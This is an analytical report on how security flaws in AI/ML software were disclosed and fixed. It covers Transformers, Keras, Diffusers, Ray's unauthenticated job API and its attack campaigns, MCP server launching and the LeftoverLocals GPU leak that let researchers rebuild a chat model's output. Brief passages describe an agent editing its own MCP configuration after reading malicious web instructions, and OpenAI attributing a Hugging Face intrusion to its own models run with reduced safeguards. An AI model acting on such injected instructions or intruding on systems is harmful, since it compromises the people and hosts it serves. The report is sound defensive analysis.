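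The CVE took longer. According to MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via _attn_implementation_internal Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), Huntr reserved the ID on 18 March and published it more than two months later. Until then, users had only a line in the release notes, which listed "a security vulnerability" among several kernel-related repairs and gave no severity. Meanwhile, any attacker who followed the project could tell where to look from the title of the public pull request, "Fix kernels security issue".

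Pluto blames this silence for slow upgrades. By its count, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers downloads nearly three months after the fix. Keras suggests that the silence is only part of the explanation. Google published its CVE records for Keras 3.10.0 in August and September 2025, and a year later 3.10.0 was still the most downloaded version of the previous quarter, with 26% of the total, according to pepy.tech's *keras*. Many of these downloads come from automated builds that use a fixed version number, which a more prominent advisory does not change.

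Pluto counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions in the 27 weeks around the exposure period. But the attack also needed the optional `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. That smaller figure is much closer to the number of installations an attacker could have reached. Pluto plausibly argues that machines with the package are the most valuable targets, since they tend to be GPU servers that hold cloud credentials.

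### When a bypass needs its own CVE ID

CNAs count flaws as separate if a developer could fix each one independently, which leaves room for judgement when somebody bypasses an earlier fix. For people who run the software, a more useful test is whether they would make the wrong decision by relying on the earlier flaw's CVE record.

CVE-2025-8747 clearly needed its own ID. Anyone who had upgraded to Keras 3.9 because of CVE-2025-1550 had closed that ticket, and only a new ID would make their scanner reopen it. The same is true of CVE-2025-9905, which affected people who had moved to 3.11.0. Both IDs should have come sooner.

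The case for giving CVE-2025-9906 its own ID is weaker. It affects the same versions as CVE-2025-8747, the same pull request fixed both, and each attack calls a Keras function that a configuration should not be able to call. The rules allow two IDs because a developer could have blocked either function alone, but the second ID gave operators no new reason to upgrade.

The Diffusers flaws all affect versions before 0.38.0, so they look similar at first. On 7 May, GitHub published an entry for the `None.py` flaw in its database and withdrew it three hours later, a few minutes before publishing one for Vancir's variants under the same title. The reviewers probably took the two for duplicates. The `None.py` advisory now includes an argument for a separate ID, on the grounds that one flaw is a misplaced check and the other is a mistake in building a file name.

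A better reason is that the flaws put different people at risk. Vancir's variants require the user to request custom code from a second repository or load a model from a local folder. A company that did neither could reasonably have put off the upgrade. The `None.py` flaw affected the ordinary command that everybody uses, so the same company would have needed to upgrade quickly. CVE-2026-44827 is now valid, but GCVE's copy of the entry still carries the 7 May withdrawal date, so software that skips withdrawn entries may overlook that copy.

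The CVE rules discourage IDs for bypasses of protections that everybody knows to be weak, but these settings don't fall into that category, even if a maintainer objects that they were never perfect. Keras calls its setting "safe", Hugging Face uses an error message to ask for explicit permission before custom code may run, and companies write security policies around both. In April 2025 PyTorch disclosed the same kind of flaw in its own restricted loading mode, under CVE-2025-32434.

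### What an advisory should say about remaining exposure

Keras's advisory for CVE-2025-1550, reproduced in Corgea's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading*, says the problem "is fixed starting with version 3.9". A more accurate advisory would have said that 3.9 restricts the lookup to Keras's own packages, but that functions in those packages remain callable and safe mode has no effect on H5 files. Readers could then have seen that the upgrade was worth installing but that loading an unknown model was still dangerous.

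Such a sentence does point attackers to the remaining weakness. A maintainer may have good reason to keep the details of a specific unfixed bypass private for a few weeks. There is less reason to keep a setting's limits private, especially in open-source code, where anyone can see which file formats the check covers. JFrog took eight days to publish the gap in 3.9, and CERT/CC had already published the one in H5.

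The advisory for Vancir's findings does better. In OSV's *Diffusers has a trust_remote_code bypass via custom_pipeline and local custom components* (2026), the maintainers list steps for people who cannot upgrade yet, such as searching a local model folder for unexpected Python files, but label them "mitigations, not fixes" and say that only upgrading is a complete remedy.

An advisory should also state the conditions an attack requires. The CVE record for CVE-2026-4372 lists every version of Transformers before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto traced the exploitable route to a change in 4.56.0. Listing too many versions is safer than listing too few, but it sends people with versions older than 4.56.0 looking for a problem they don't have. Users would also want to know early on that the attack needs the `kernels` package, because checking for one package takes a minute, while upgrading a production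 system from version 4 to version 5 can take weeks.

### "Load only trusted models"

Maintainers often answer reports like these by telling users to load only models they trust. Google made this argument in 2024, and the advisories for Keras and Diffusers give the same advice as a workaround. Some vendors offer only this advice. The Zero Day Initiative (2025), which buys vulnerability reports and passes them to vendors, sent one company a report about unsafe loading of model checkpoints. Three days later, the company confirmed that it would change nothing and closed the report as "informative".

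The advice is sound but limited. It has no drawbacks and protects against bypasses that nobody has found yet. The finders agree with its premise. Pluto concludes that people should treat loading a model as running code, whatever the settings, which is close to what TensorFlow's documentation says.

The advice to load only trusted models is a poor reason to leave a bypass unfixed, because people who follow it have little use for `safe_mode` or `trust_remote_code`. These settings are for people who load models from strangers, and a maintainer who offers them has accepted that people will do so.

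Users also have few ways to judge whom to trust, and popularity can mislead them. In spring 2026 a malicious repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list and collected about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, according to Pluto. Automated traffic may account for some of those downloads. The repository contained a program that stole browser data and SSH keys, though victims had to start a script themselves.

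A trustworthy author also doesn't guarantee a trustworthy file. The timing attacks change a model after a user or scanner has checked it. Intruders can also breach the site that hosts the models. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers and moved into several internal systems. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no sign that any public model had been changed, but an intruder who could change one could use it to attack anyone who trusts its author.

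JFrog and Pluto both recommend isolating models from unknown authors. Pluto recommends loading them in a container with no credentials, no outbound network access and limited file access, so that an attacker who bypasses the library's setting finds little to steal and no way to send it out. A company can build this into its system for testing new models, but a researcher trying out a model on a laptop probably won't set it up and will still depend on the default settings.

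## Ray and the Model Context Protocol: when maintainers say the behaviour is intended

Advice to run servers only on a trusted network is similar to advice to load only trusted models. Anyscale, which develops Ray, gave this advice in November 2023 when it declined to fix CVE-2023-48022. Ray is an open-source system that spreads AI work, such as training a model, over many machines. The flaw lets anyone who can reach these machines over the network run code on them. Attackers have used it in at least two campaigns, and Anyscale has since moved towards requiring a secret token by default.

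### A job interface without authentication

Ray runs on a group of machines called a cluster. One machine, the head node, coordinates the others. Users can monitor the cluster through a web page called the dashboard. The dashboard's port also accepts jobs, which are scripts or commands that users send for Ray to run on the cluster.

Saglam (2026) of Anyscale points out in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that Ray's purpose is to run submitted code. But until late 2025 Ray had no way to check who had submitted the code, so an attacker who could reach the port needed no password and no help from a user.

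The security company Bishop Fox reported this and two other Ray flaws to Anyscale, according to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*. By November 2023 Anyscale was dealing with five CVE IDs. It fixed four of the flaws in Ray 2.8.1 and left the job interface unchanged. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, Anyscale reasoned that Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster, so a lack of authentication inside it is a design decision. Anyscale called the behaviour "an expected behavior and a product feature", according to VentureBeat. It nevertheless planned to add authentication in a later release as an extra layer of defence.

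### What the "disputed" tag did to scanners

MITRE published the CVE record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), on 28 November 2023. The record is tagged "disputed" and gives Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. Scanners could still report the disputed flaw, but the record gave them little usable information because MITRE entered "n/a" for the vendor, product and version, and mentioned versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 only in the description.

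CISA later added those two versions to its section of the record in machine-readable form, along with a score of 9.8. But the job interface worked the same way in other releases. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which draws directly on the CVE record, still matched only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0 in October 2026. A scanner relying on that entry would report nothing for a cluster running 2.7.0 or 2.40.0.

The advisory in GitHub's database appeared on the same day as the CVE record, but a copy from October 2024 in CERT.dk's *GHSA-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) lists no affected package, so Dependabot had no package to match. GitHub reviewed the advisory on 30 September 2025, 22 months after publication, according to OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023). It now covers every version up to 2.49.2 and lists no fixed version.

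The upper limit repeats the mistake in the first Transformers note. Version 2.49.2 was probably the newest release when GitHub reviewed the advisory, but the job interface did not change in 2.50.0. Upgrading to 2.50.0 or 2.51.0 would have cleared the alert but left the port open. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) had the same limit in May 2026 and stated that no solution was available, although Ray had offered optional authentication for six months and the entry linked to the instructions.

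Other databases were also late. Red Hat opened its tracking entry in August 2025 (Red Hat, *CVE-2023-48022 ray*, 2025), and Python's advisory database followed on 29 June 2026 (OSV, *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API*, 2026).

CISA and NVD also put the flaw in the wrong category. They classify it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf, but the record's description is about missing authentication. Dark Reading's account of Bishop Fox's report describes CVE-2023-48022 as request forgery and CVE-2023-48023 as missing authentication. Somebody probably swapped the two numbers early on, and nobody corrected the classification.

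It is hard to say how much of this the dispute caused. MITRE could have left the same fields empty for an undisputed flaw, and neither GitHub nor Red Hat has explained its delay. But a maintainer who considers a record irrelevant has little reason to do what Hugging Face did for Transformers and correct the version range. Because Anyscale planned no fix, the databases also had no safe version to recommend.

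In April 2024 Tenable released a check that examines a Ray dashboard over the network. This suits the flaw better than comparing version numbers, because the danger depended on who could reach the port. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) also advises owners to review the cluster's security boundary and add layers of defence. Given this check, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) make too strong a claim in *ShadowRay 2.0* when they say that code-scanning and misconfiguration tools cannot detect these attacks because the maintainers disputed the flaw. Both work for Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs.

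### The ShadowRay campaign of 2024

In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers were using the flaw, which it named ShadowRay. Oligo had seen exploitation going back to late 2023, around the time the CVE record appeared. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the victims' machines and stole secrets from running AI workloads. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, reported in *March 28, 2024* (2024) that the leaked data included database credentials, password hashes, and tokens for Slack and the payment service Stripe.

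Oligo said attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers. Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget. Anyscale later wrote that Oligo had contacted it with what the researchers called evidence of attacks on "misconfigured" clusters. It added that the clusters it hosts for paying customers were not affected, because they had authentication enabled.

Anyscale responded with a free tool that shows operators whether outsiders can reach their cluster. A script on the cluster has an outside server try to connect to Ray's ports, and warns the operator if a connection succeeds. The warning text on Ray's code page describes this as "an extremely unsafe configuration" and instructs the operator to confirm the result and shut the cluster down immediately. The tool was useful to anyone who suspected a problem, but operators had to know about it and choose to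 run it.

CISA's part of the CVE record did not reflect the attacks. On 29 March 2024, a day after Censys repeated Oligo's report, CISA entered the exploitation status as "poc", meaning a public proof of concept existed. The entry was still the same when MITRE revised the record in December 2025. A company that patches actively exploited flaws first would have had no reason to prioritise this one based on that field.

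### The second campaign, November 2025

In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found a new group of attackers using the same flaw, and saw signs that the operation might date back to September 2024. The group called itself IronErn440. Its programs searched for open Ray dashboards, took over the clusters behind them and used those clusters to look for more victims.

Once inside, the attackers needed little beyond Ray's normal functions, which they used to list the machines in the cluster and run their program on each. The program used about 60% of the processors, probably to avoid notice, and Ray's dashboard showed the graphics chips as idle while the attackers mined on them. They also shut down rival miners, since several groups had broken into the same clusters. Comments in the attack code suggested that a language model had written much of it.

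One compromised cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. In another case the attackers could reach a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Oligo also found database passwords that the attackers had collected, and signs that they were using clusters to flood other websites with traffic.

Oligo reported the group's account to GitLab, which removed it on 5 November. Five days later the attackers were using GitHub instead. GitHub blocked their new account on 17 November, but they had another within two hours. Removing the accounts interrupted the campaign only briefly and left the clusters open until their owners closed them.

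Lumelsky and Elbaz partly blame the dispute for the continued attacks. Yet they write that the attackers "just used Ray's features as designed", and call the behaviour safe in a trusted environment that is not exposed to the internet. They agree with Anyscale about how Ray works and where it is safe, but disagree over what to do about the people who run it elsewhere.

### How many servers were exposed

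Estimates of the number of exposed servers vary by a factor of several hundred, partly because they count different things.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 28 March 2024 | Hosts with a Ray dashboard visible in its scans | 315 |
| Oligo | March 2024 | Exposed Ray servers | Thousands |
| Oligo | November 2025 | Exposed Ray servers listed by the search engine Shodan, including honeypots | More than 230,000 |

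The 315 hosts could be consistent with thousands of compromised servers if most of the servers sat in large clusters, each behind a single dashboard. Censys could not tell which versions the hosts were running. It found a login page on 77% of them, although Ray had no login of its own at the time. Those pages may have belonged to other services on the same machines, or to a proxy that protected the dashboard.

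The later figure needs more caution. It comes from Oligo's search for Ray in the records of Shodan, a service that scans the internet and records which systems respond. Lumelsky and Elbaz give the total as more than 230,000 in one place and more than 200,000 in another. They also call it a tenfold increase on the few thousand of 2024, but that would be only tens of thousands. They acknowledge that some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, but do not estimate how many.

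Honeypots can dominate such a count. VulnCheck examined 240,000 apparent servers running Confluence, a workplace wiki, and found that only about 4,200 seemed to be real. If the same share applied to Ray, about 4,000 of the 230,000 results would be real servers. Ray's share may well differ, but honeypot operators have an obvious reason to imitate software with a widely publicised flaw that attackers already exploit.

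Censys (2026) found about 183,000 internet addresses exposing at least one of 43 AI tools in October 2025, a month before Oligo's report, and more than 294,000 about nine months later. Oligo's figure for Ray alone was larger than Censys's October figure for all 43 tools. This is another reason to doubt Oligo's figure if Ray was among those tools, but Censys's preview does not list them, so the two counts may cover different software.

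The evidence supports the claim that at least hundreds of dashboards were exposed in 2024 and that attackers were still finding large, real clusters in late 2025, but it does not establish that exposure grew a hundredfold. The share of operators who ignored the documentation is also unknown, because none of the counts includes the total number of Ray clusters.

### Authentication arrives as an option

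Three days after Oligo's second report, Anyscale announced that Ray would have built-in authentication. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, calls it "a missing layer" in Ray's security. The feature shipped in Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025, two years after Anyscale first said it planned to add authentication.

All machines in the cluster and every program that connects to it share one token, and Ray rejects requests without it. The token does not expire, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so anyone who can read the network traffic can copy it. Ray's documentation therefore still tells users not to expose clusters directly to the internet without encryption.

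Version 2.52.0 left authentication off unless the operator set `RAY_AUTH_MODE=token`. Saglam had announced that the feature would "ship as an opt-out" at first and become the default later. "Opt-out" normally means that a feature is on unless the user disables it, so someone who read only the announcement could have upgraded and believed the cluster was protected.

The same day, VulnCheck assigned a second CVE ID, CVE-2025-34351, because the new authentication was off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* credits Jonathan Leitschuh and gives a score of 9.3. Six days later, VulnCheck withdrew the ID at the request of MITRE, which assigns IDs itself and oversees other CNAs.

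NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) gives two reasons for the rejection. The first, that the ID conflicted with CVE-2023-48022, is sound, since both records describe an attacker submitting jobs without authentication. The second, that the assignment "did not identify a valid vulnerability based on the vendor's product security model", is harder to reconcile with the older record, because the same security model would also rule out CVE-2023-48022, which MITRE kept. On 17 December MITRE noted in that record that users of Ray 2.52.0 and later can choose token authentication.

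GitHub had reviewed its advisory for the second ID a day before the ID was rejected. OSV's copy, *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025), last modified on 4 February 2026, still rated the issue critical and listed 2.52.0 as the last affected version. Scanners using that entry would report a rejected ID for 2.52.0 but would not flag the next release, which had the same default.

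### A flaw inside the trusted network

Ray 2.52.0 also fixed CVE-2025-62593, which bears on Anyscale's original argument. Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, where only programs on the same machine can reach it. This follows the advice to keep Ray off untrusted networks. But a web browser on the laptop can also reach Ray, and it runs code from untrusted websites.

Ray tried to block browser requests by checking the field that identifies the program sending each request, but in Firefox and Safari a web page could change that field. An attacker who also made the browser treat the attacker's site and the local Ray dashboard as the same site could submit a job when a developer did no more than open a malicious page. Saglam says Ray now properly controls which sites may send requests.

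Anyscale accepted this as a vulnerability and published an advisory. On 17 August 2026 CISA added the vulnerability to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and gave US federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam acknowledges that a token would have stopped the attack, because a malicious page could not have read or guessed it. The missing authentication therefore put people at risk even when they followed the documentation.

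### From an option to the default

In August 2026 authentication was still off by default. Ray's documentation from the autumn describes a change in two steps.

| Ray version | Cluster that a script starts on one machine | Head node that an operator starts without a token | Clusters of several machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No authentication available | Starts unprotected | No authentication available |
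| From 2.52 until 2.59 | Off unless the user turns it on | Starts unprotected | Off unless the operator turns it on |
| From 2.59 until 2.61 | On, with a token created automatically | Starts unprotected, with a warning | Needs manual setup |
| 2.61 | On, with a token created automatically | Refuses to start | On |

The important change in 2.61, shown in the third column, is how Ray handles a missing token. Under 2.59, an operator who forgot to create a token got a working, open cluster and a line in a log. Ray's documentation for 2.61 says the command will fail before anything starts. If one machine has authentication on and another has it off, the connection also fails rather than falling back to an open one.

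The documentation also shows why the change took time. Every machine and client needs the same token, as do tools that collect performance data. Operators who build clusters by hand must copy it to each machine and client. An upgrade can therefore stop a working cluster until somebody distributes the token. In mid-November the documentation included instructions to do this before upgrading to 2.61.

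Operators can still turn authentication off with `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled`, but they must set it on every machine and client, and the head node logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code. Anyone running an open cluster on 2.61 will therefore have chosen to do so. Clusters on older versions will keep their old behaviour until someone upgrades them, and some vulnerability databases still list no solution.

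### Programs started through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, raises a similar question about software that runs programs by design. MCP connects AI models to tools such as file systems and databases. The application that contains the model connects to a program called an MCP server, which provides the tool.

When the application and the server are on the same machine, the application usually starts the server itself. It reads a command from its configuration, runs the program that the command names, and exchanges messages with that program. The security company OX Security published a report on this step in 2026. The risk is that anyone who can change the configuration can choose which program runs, and that program has the same access to files and passwords as the application.

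Maintainers have a good case for calling this behaviour intended on a personal computer. The owner writes the configuration and could start the same program by hand, so MCP gives the owner no new power. A protocol for starting local tools also has to run programs.

The case is weaker when someone other than the owner can supply the command. A web service might let customers add MCP servers through a form, and a customer could then run programs on the company's machine. A coding assistant might read its configuration from a project folder that the user downloaded from a stranger. An agent with permission to edit files might change its own configuration after reading malicious instructions on a web page. In all three examples, the application's developer has let an outsider write text that the protocol assumes the owner controls.

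As with pickle, the CVE rules allow separate IDs for products that misuse the feature. Anthropic could therefore treat the protocol's behaviour as intended while a web service built on it received a CVE ID for accepting commands from its customers. But separate IDs don't prevent the next developer from making the same mistake, whereas changing the shared code that developers use to add MCP could protect many products at once.

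Such a change would have limits. The shared code could allow only approved programs, but an approved program such as Python can run almost anything, depending on its arguments. Keras had the same problem with approved functions. The shared code could instead show the full command and require consent, which would help a person at a computer but not an unattended web service. The shared code also can't reliably distinguish the owner's commands from a stranger's, so the application's developer has to do that.

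Exposure counts like those used for Ray are a poor measure of this risk. Censys includes MCP servers in its work on exposed AI systems, but a scan finds only those that accept connections over the internet. A server that an application starts on the same machine may not open a port.

### Whose responsibility is an unsafe default?

Anyscale bases its argument on the fact that Ray is supposed to run submitted code. This distinguishes Ray from SGLang, where nobody wanted a message between processes to start a program. But it does not justify running code from everyone, since Anyscale's hosted clusters performed the same function with authentication.

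The argument also relies on Ray's documentation, which did tell operators to keep Ray on a trusted network. But the operator who reads it may not be the person who opened the port. Saglam now tells users to check container images and Helm charts (ready-made packages and templates for installing software) for a setting that makes the dashboard reachable from all networks. A company can inherit this setting from either without deciding to expose its cluster.

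The last step in the argument is that an operator who exposes the port is responsible for what follows. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, especially when the operator is a company with a cluster worth millions of dollars and staff to look after it. But it does not follow that Ray needed no change, because the maintainer can be in the best position to prevent the harm even when the operator is careless. The browser attack also reached developers who had not been careless.

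The opposing argument is that the default allows harm. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, said that an interface without authentication could at least block access from outside the immediate network by default. This would have stopped strangers from submitting jobs over the internet without compromising Ray's purpose, but it would not have prevented the browser attack.

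The count of 230,000 servers overstates the support for the claim that many operators leave the default exposed, because it includes an unknown number of decoys. But critics don't need a number that large to make their argument. Attackers in two campaigns found enough real clusters to be worth attacking, and the second campaign came 20 months after Anyscale published warnings and a free checking tool, which had not protected those victims.

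Critics also need to show that a safer default was practical. The new token system suggests it was, though with some added burden for operators of large clusters. Requiring a token for everyone in November 2023 would have broken many installations, which is a fair reason for a gradual change but not for taking two years to offer even an optional token. Anyscale could also have required a token for new single-machine clusters much earlier, because Ray can create that token without the user's help.

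On this evidence, assigning CVE-2023-48022 was justified, although its score of 9.8 describes the danger only where an attacker can reach the cluster. The record would have been more useful if it had covered all versions without authentication and included advice to check network settings. Anyscale would not have had to give up its position, since the record already had room to state it.

Ray 2.61 will allow a better test of the two arguments. Researchers could count dashboards that require a token separately from those that do not, exclude likely honeypots, and repeat the count as operators upgrade. If open clusters become rare among the newer versions, the old default caused much of the exposure. If many operators turn authentication off and leave their ports open anyway, Anyscale will have a stronger case for blaming how people run Ray.

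## LeftoverLocals: one flaw, several GPU makers and uneven fixes

LeftoverLocals is a flaw in GPUs from several competing makers, so no single company could fix it the way Anyscale could change Ray's default. The chips did not clear a small area of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there, including parts of a language model's answers. Tyler Sorensen of the security company Trail of Bits found the flaw in 2023. CERT/CC coordinated the case as VU#446598 and published it in January 2024 with one identifier, CVE-2023-4969. Some AMD graphics cards were still waiting for an update 18 months later.

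### Memory that nobody cleared

Each of a GPU's many parallel compute units has a small, fast store called local memory, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes, for values that a program needs repeatedly. Running an AI model involves launching many short GPU programs, called kernels, in sequence, for example one for each layer. On the affected GPUs, values stayed in local memory after a kernel finished, and the next kernel could read them even if it belonged to another user.

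Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a test with two small programs. The "writer" fills local memory with a marker value, and the "listener" copies whatever it finds there. If the listener reliably finds the marker, the GPU leaks data between programs. The listener's kernel takes fewer than ten lines of code and usually needs no special privileges.

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), a paper based on the same post, lists the devices tested. Three Apple devices, three AMD GPUs and two Android phones with Qualcomm chips leaked data. Devices with NVIDIA, Intel and Imagination GPUs returned only zeros. Three devices with Arm GPUs returned other data but not the marker, and Arm concluded that the data came from the listener's own process. The paper gives a total of 11 devices, although its tables list 14.

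### How the listener rebuilt a chat

Trail of Bits then attacked a chat with a language model. The victim ran a 7-billion-parameter model in llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models, on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. This card has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, about 5.5 megabytes in all. The listener could copy all of this memory on each run.

Trail of Bits puts the leak at about 181 megabytes per query, which matches 5.5 megabytes for each of the model's 33 layers. A language model runs all its layers once for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so the figure seems to cover a single token, and a long answer would leak far more.

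The attack had two stages. First, the listener collected about 80 megabytes of the model's weights, enough to recognise which public model the victim was using, so the attacker could download the same one. Second, the listener waited for the last layer, which multiplies about 128 megabytes of weights by a list of numbers only 4 kilobytes long. The weights were too large to steal, but the attacker already had them from the download. The list fitted into local memory, so the listener could copy all of it, repeat the multiplication and obtain the victim's next token.

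The reconstructed text was close to the original, though Trail of Bits gives no error rate. Some words were repeated or missing, and others were replaced by related ones, such as the name of a different technology company.

The researchers simplified one part of the attack for their demonstration. They replaced llama.cpp's code for the last multiplication, which kept only partial results in local memory, with a version that kept the whole list there. They say an attacker could get the same results from the original code with more complicated mathematics.

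The attacker's program also had to run on the victim's machine at the same time. Trail of Bits saw the leak on shared Linux servers, including between Docker containers, and on desktop computers. It considered large cloud providers less likely to be exposed, because they rarely let customers share a GPU without partitioning it. On phones, the malicious app had to be on the screen beside the victim's app or replace it quickly. Web pages could not carry out the attack, because browsers clear the GPU's local memory before a page can use it. People who shared a server with users they did not fully trust were probably most at risk.

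### 130 days under embargo

Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. Three days later CERT/CC began contacting vendors and set a preliminary publication date of 11 December, which gave them about twice its usual 45 days. AMD and Qualcomm acknowledged the report that week. On 22 September the case expanded to include the Khronos Group, which maintains OpenCL and Vulkan, two standards for programming GPUs. NVIDIA replied on 29 September that its devices were not affected.

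On 22 November, Trail of Bits extended the embargo to 16 January 2024 after vendors asked for more time. Several vendors provided important information only in the last week of the embargo. On 11 January, Trail of Bits learned that Qualcomm had a patch for some devices, and Google said that ChromeOS updates due on publication day would include mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm chips. Apple, which CERT/CC had tried to reach several times, first replied on 13 January.

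The next day Google reported that some GPUs from a fourth maker, Imagination, also leaked data. The finder learned this only after Imagination had sent its customers a fix in December.

Trail of Bits says vendors had 125 days to test and repair their products. It published the flaw 130 days after reporting it, so the 125 days probably began when CERT/CC first notified the vendors.

### What the vendors did

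The table shows the position at publication, except for AMD, whose entry runs to July 2025.

| Vendor | Trail of Bits' test | Remedy | Devices left without a remedy | Stated performance cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation) and MacBook Air (M2) leaked | New hardware with A17 and M3 processors; the iPad Air also appeared patched | MacBook Air (M2); Apple gave no full list | None given |
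| AMD | All three GPUs leaked | Driver updates from May 2024, with firmware for one product; the new mode is off by default | Several older series on Windows, with updates planned for October 2025 | Depends on how many processes would have shared the GPU |
| Qualcomm | Both phones leaked | Firmware 2.07 for some devices | Possibly others | None given |
| Imagination | No leak on the one device tested; Google found leaks on others | Driver kit 23.3, December 2023 | Depends on whether device makers pass on the fix | None given |
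| NVIDIA | No leak | Not needed | None known | Not applicable |
| Arm | Other data, but not the marker | Not needed, according to Arm | None known | Not applicable |
| Intel | No leak; no reply to Trail of Bits | Not needed, according to CERT/CC's list | None known | Not applicable |

Apple told CERT/CC that fixes had shipped with its A17 and M3 processors. The first iPhones with an A17 went on sale in September 2023, about two weeks after the report, so Apple had probably made the A17 fix before Trail of Bits contacted anyone. These fixes protect only people who buy the new hardware. The iPad result suggests that Apple could fix at least one older device with software, but Apple did not tell Trail of Bits which devices had received patches.

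Qualcomm and Imagination depend on other companies to deliver their fixes. A phone maker has to include the new firmware or driver in its own update, test it and send it to users. Owners of AMD-based computers can face a similar wait. Lenovo's AMD graphics driver update for this flaw appeared in May 2025, 16 months after the flaw became public, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Lenovo update for AMD Graphics driver* (2025).

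### AMD's optional mode

AMD's remedy, described in its bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, is a new operating mode that an administrator has to turn on. In this mode, the GPU does not run processes in parallel, and it clears leftover data before switching from one to the next. Giving up parallel work reduces performance more than the clearing does, but AMD gives no figures for either.

The updates arrived slowly. AMD planned to introduce the mode in March 2024, according to a summary of its first bulletin in Vulners' *GPU Memory Leaks* (2024), but the rollout began in May. That month, the MI300X, a data-centre GPU, received a driver update to separate virtual machines sharing the chip. The older MI210 got its equivalent in June 2025. The Windows driver for the RX 7900 XT, the card in the chat demonstration, is dated 5 June 2025, nearly 17 months after LeftoverLocals was published. AMD's list also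 includes newer products that need the mode, such as the Radeon RX 9000 series.

The bulletin now says the mode clears "registers", another small store inside the GPU, but LeftoverLocals concerns local memory. The Vulners summary of the bulletin's original version mentions local memory. AMD uses the same wording about registers in *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin on a related leak, so it may have reused the text. The mode probably clears both, but an administrator cannot confirm that from the current description.

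Mesa, an open-source collection of graphics drivers, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs after a program finished, but it used a second kernel to do the clearing. An attacker's kernel could run between the two and read the data first. Trail of Bits says the GPU must treat the program and the clearing as one step that nothing can interrupt. Its tests suggest that NVIDIA and Intel GPUs already clear local memory, so the overhead is evidently acceptable on at least some designs.

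Programmers could also clear local memory at the end of their own kernels. But a compiler may delete the instructions that do this, because the program never reads the zeros they write. This fix also requires changing every kernel that uses local memory, including those deep inside mathematical libraries, and few people who run language models could do that.

### Whom to tell, and when

Much of the older advice on disclosure assumes one finder and one vendor. Communication gets harder with more participants because, as CERT/CC points out, N participants form N(N−1)/2 pairs. Its LeftoverLocals note lists 12 vendors. With Qualcomm, Khronos, Trail of Bits and CERT/CC itself, that makes at least 16 participants and 120 pairs. If everyone communicates through a coordinator, 15 connections are enough.

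In *Designing Vultron*, Householder (2022) recommends including every known vendor of affected software in a disclosure case. Some companies want to limit embargoed cases to vendors who can write a fix. CERT/CC considers that limit appropriate for simple cases but too narrow when a flaw affects many industries.

The LeftoverLocals case supports involving more parties in coordination. Google found affected Imagination devices that Trail of Bits' test had missed, and Khronos put the researchers in touch with several GPU makers. The embargo lasted until the planned date despite the number of participants.

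In its vendor list, CERT/CC also marks Vivante Health, a digestive-health company, as not affected. It probably meant Vivante, which designs GPUs. If only the label was wrong, the mistake was harmless, but inviting the wrong company would have revealed an unpublished flaw to people who could do nothing about it.

Vendors also have different disclosure rules, so a coordinator may need to notify them at different times. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Policy Formalization* gives an example in which one party needs at least 90 days before publication and another will keep the vulnerability secret for at most five days. The coordinator can tell the first party 85 days before the second, so that both periods end together. CERT/CC calls this the Thanksgiving Dinner problem, because dishes with different cooking times have to be ready at the same time.

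This doesn't work when the slower company depends on the faster one. A phone maker cannot test a repaired GPU driver until the GPU maker has written it. If the GPU maker publishes as soon as its driver is ready, the phone maker's customers are exposed during testing.

### One CVE ID for several products

CERT/CC assigned one CVE ID to the whole case. The current CVE rules would favour assigning several, because AMD, Apple and Qualcomm each had to fix its own products.

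The Vulkan standard forbids an implementation from exposing one process's memory to another when the operating system guarantees that the two are isolated. The products broke that rule, so the standard did not cause the flaw. A single ID would make more sense if the mistake were in a standard shared by all the GPU makers.

The shared ID has led to confusing records. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2023-4969* lists versions of OpenCL and Vulkan as affected products, alongside AMD's chips and Imagination's driver kit. NVIDIA's cards support both standards, so a scanner that relies on this list could flag a card that does not leak. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-4969* describes only a flaw in AMD products, so the owner of an affected Qualcomm device could wrongly conclude that the CVE did not apply.

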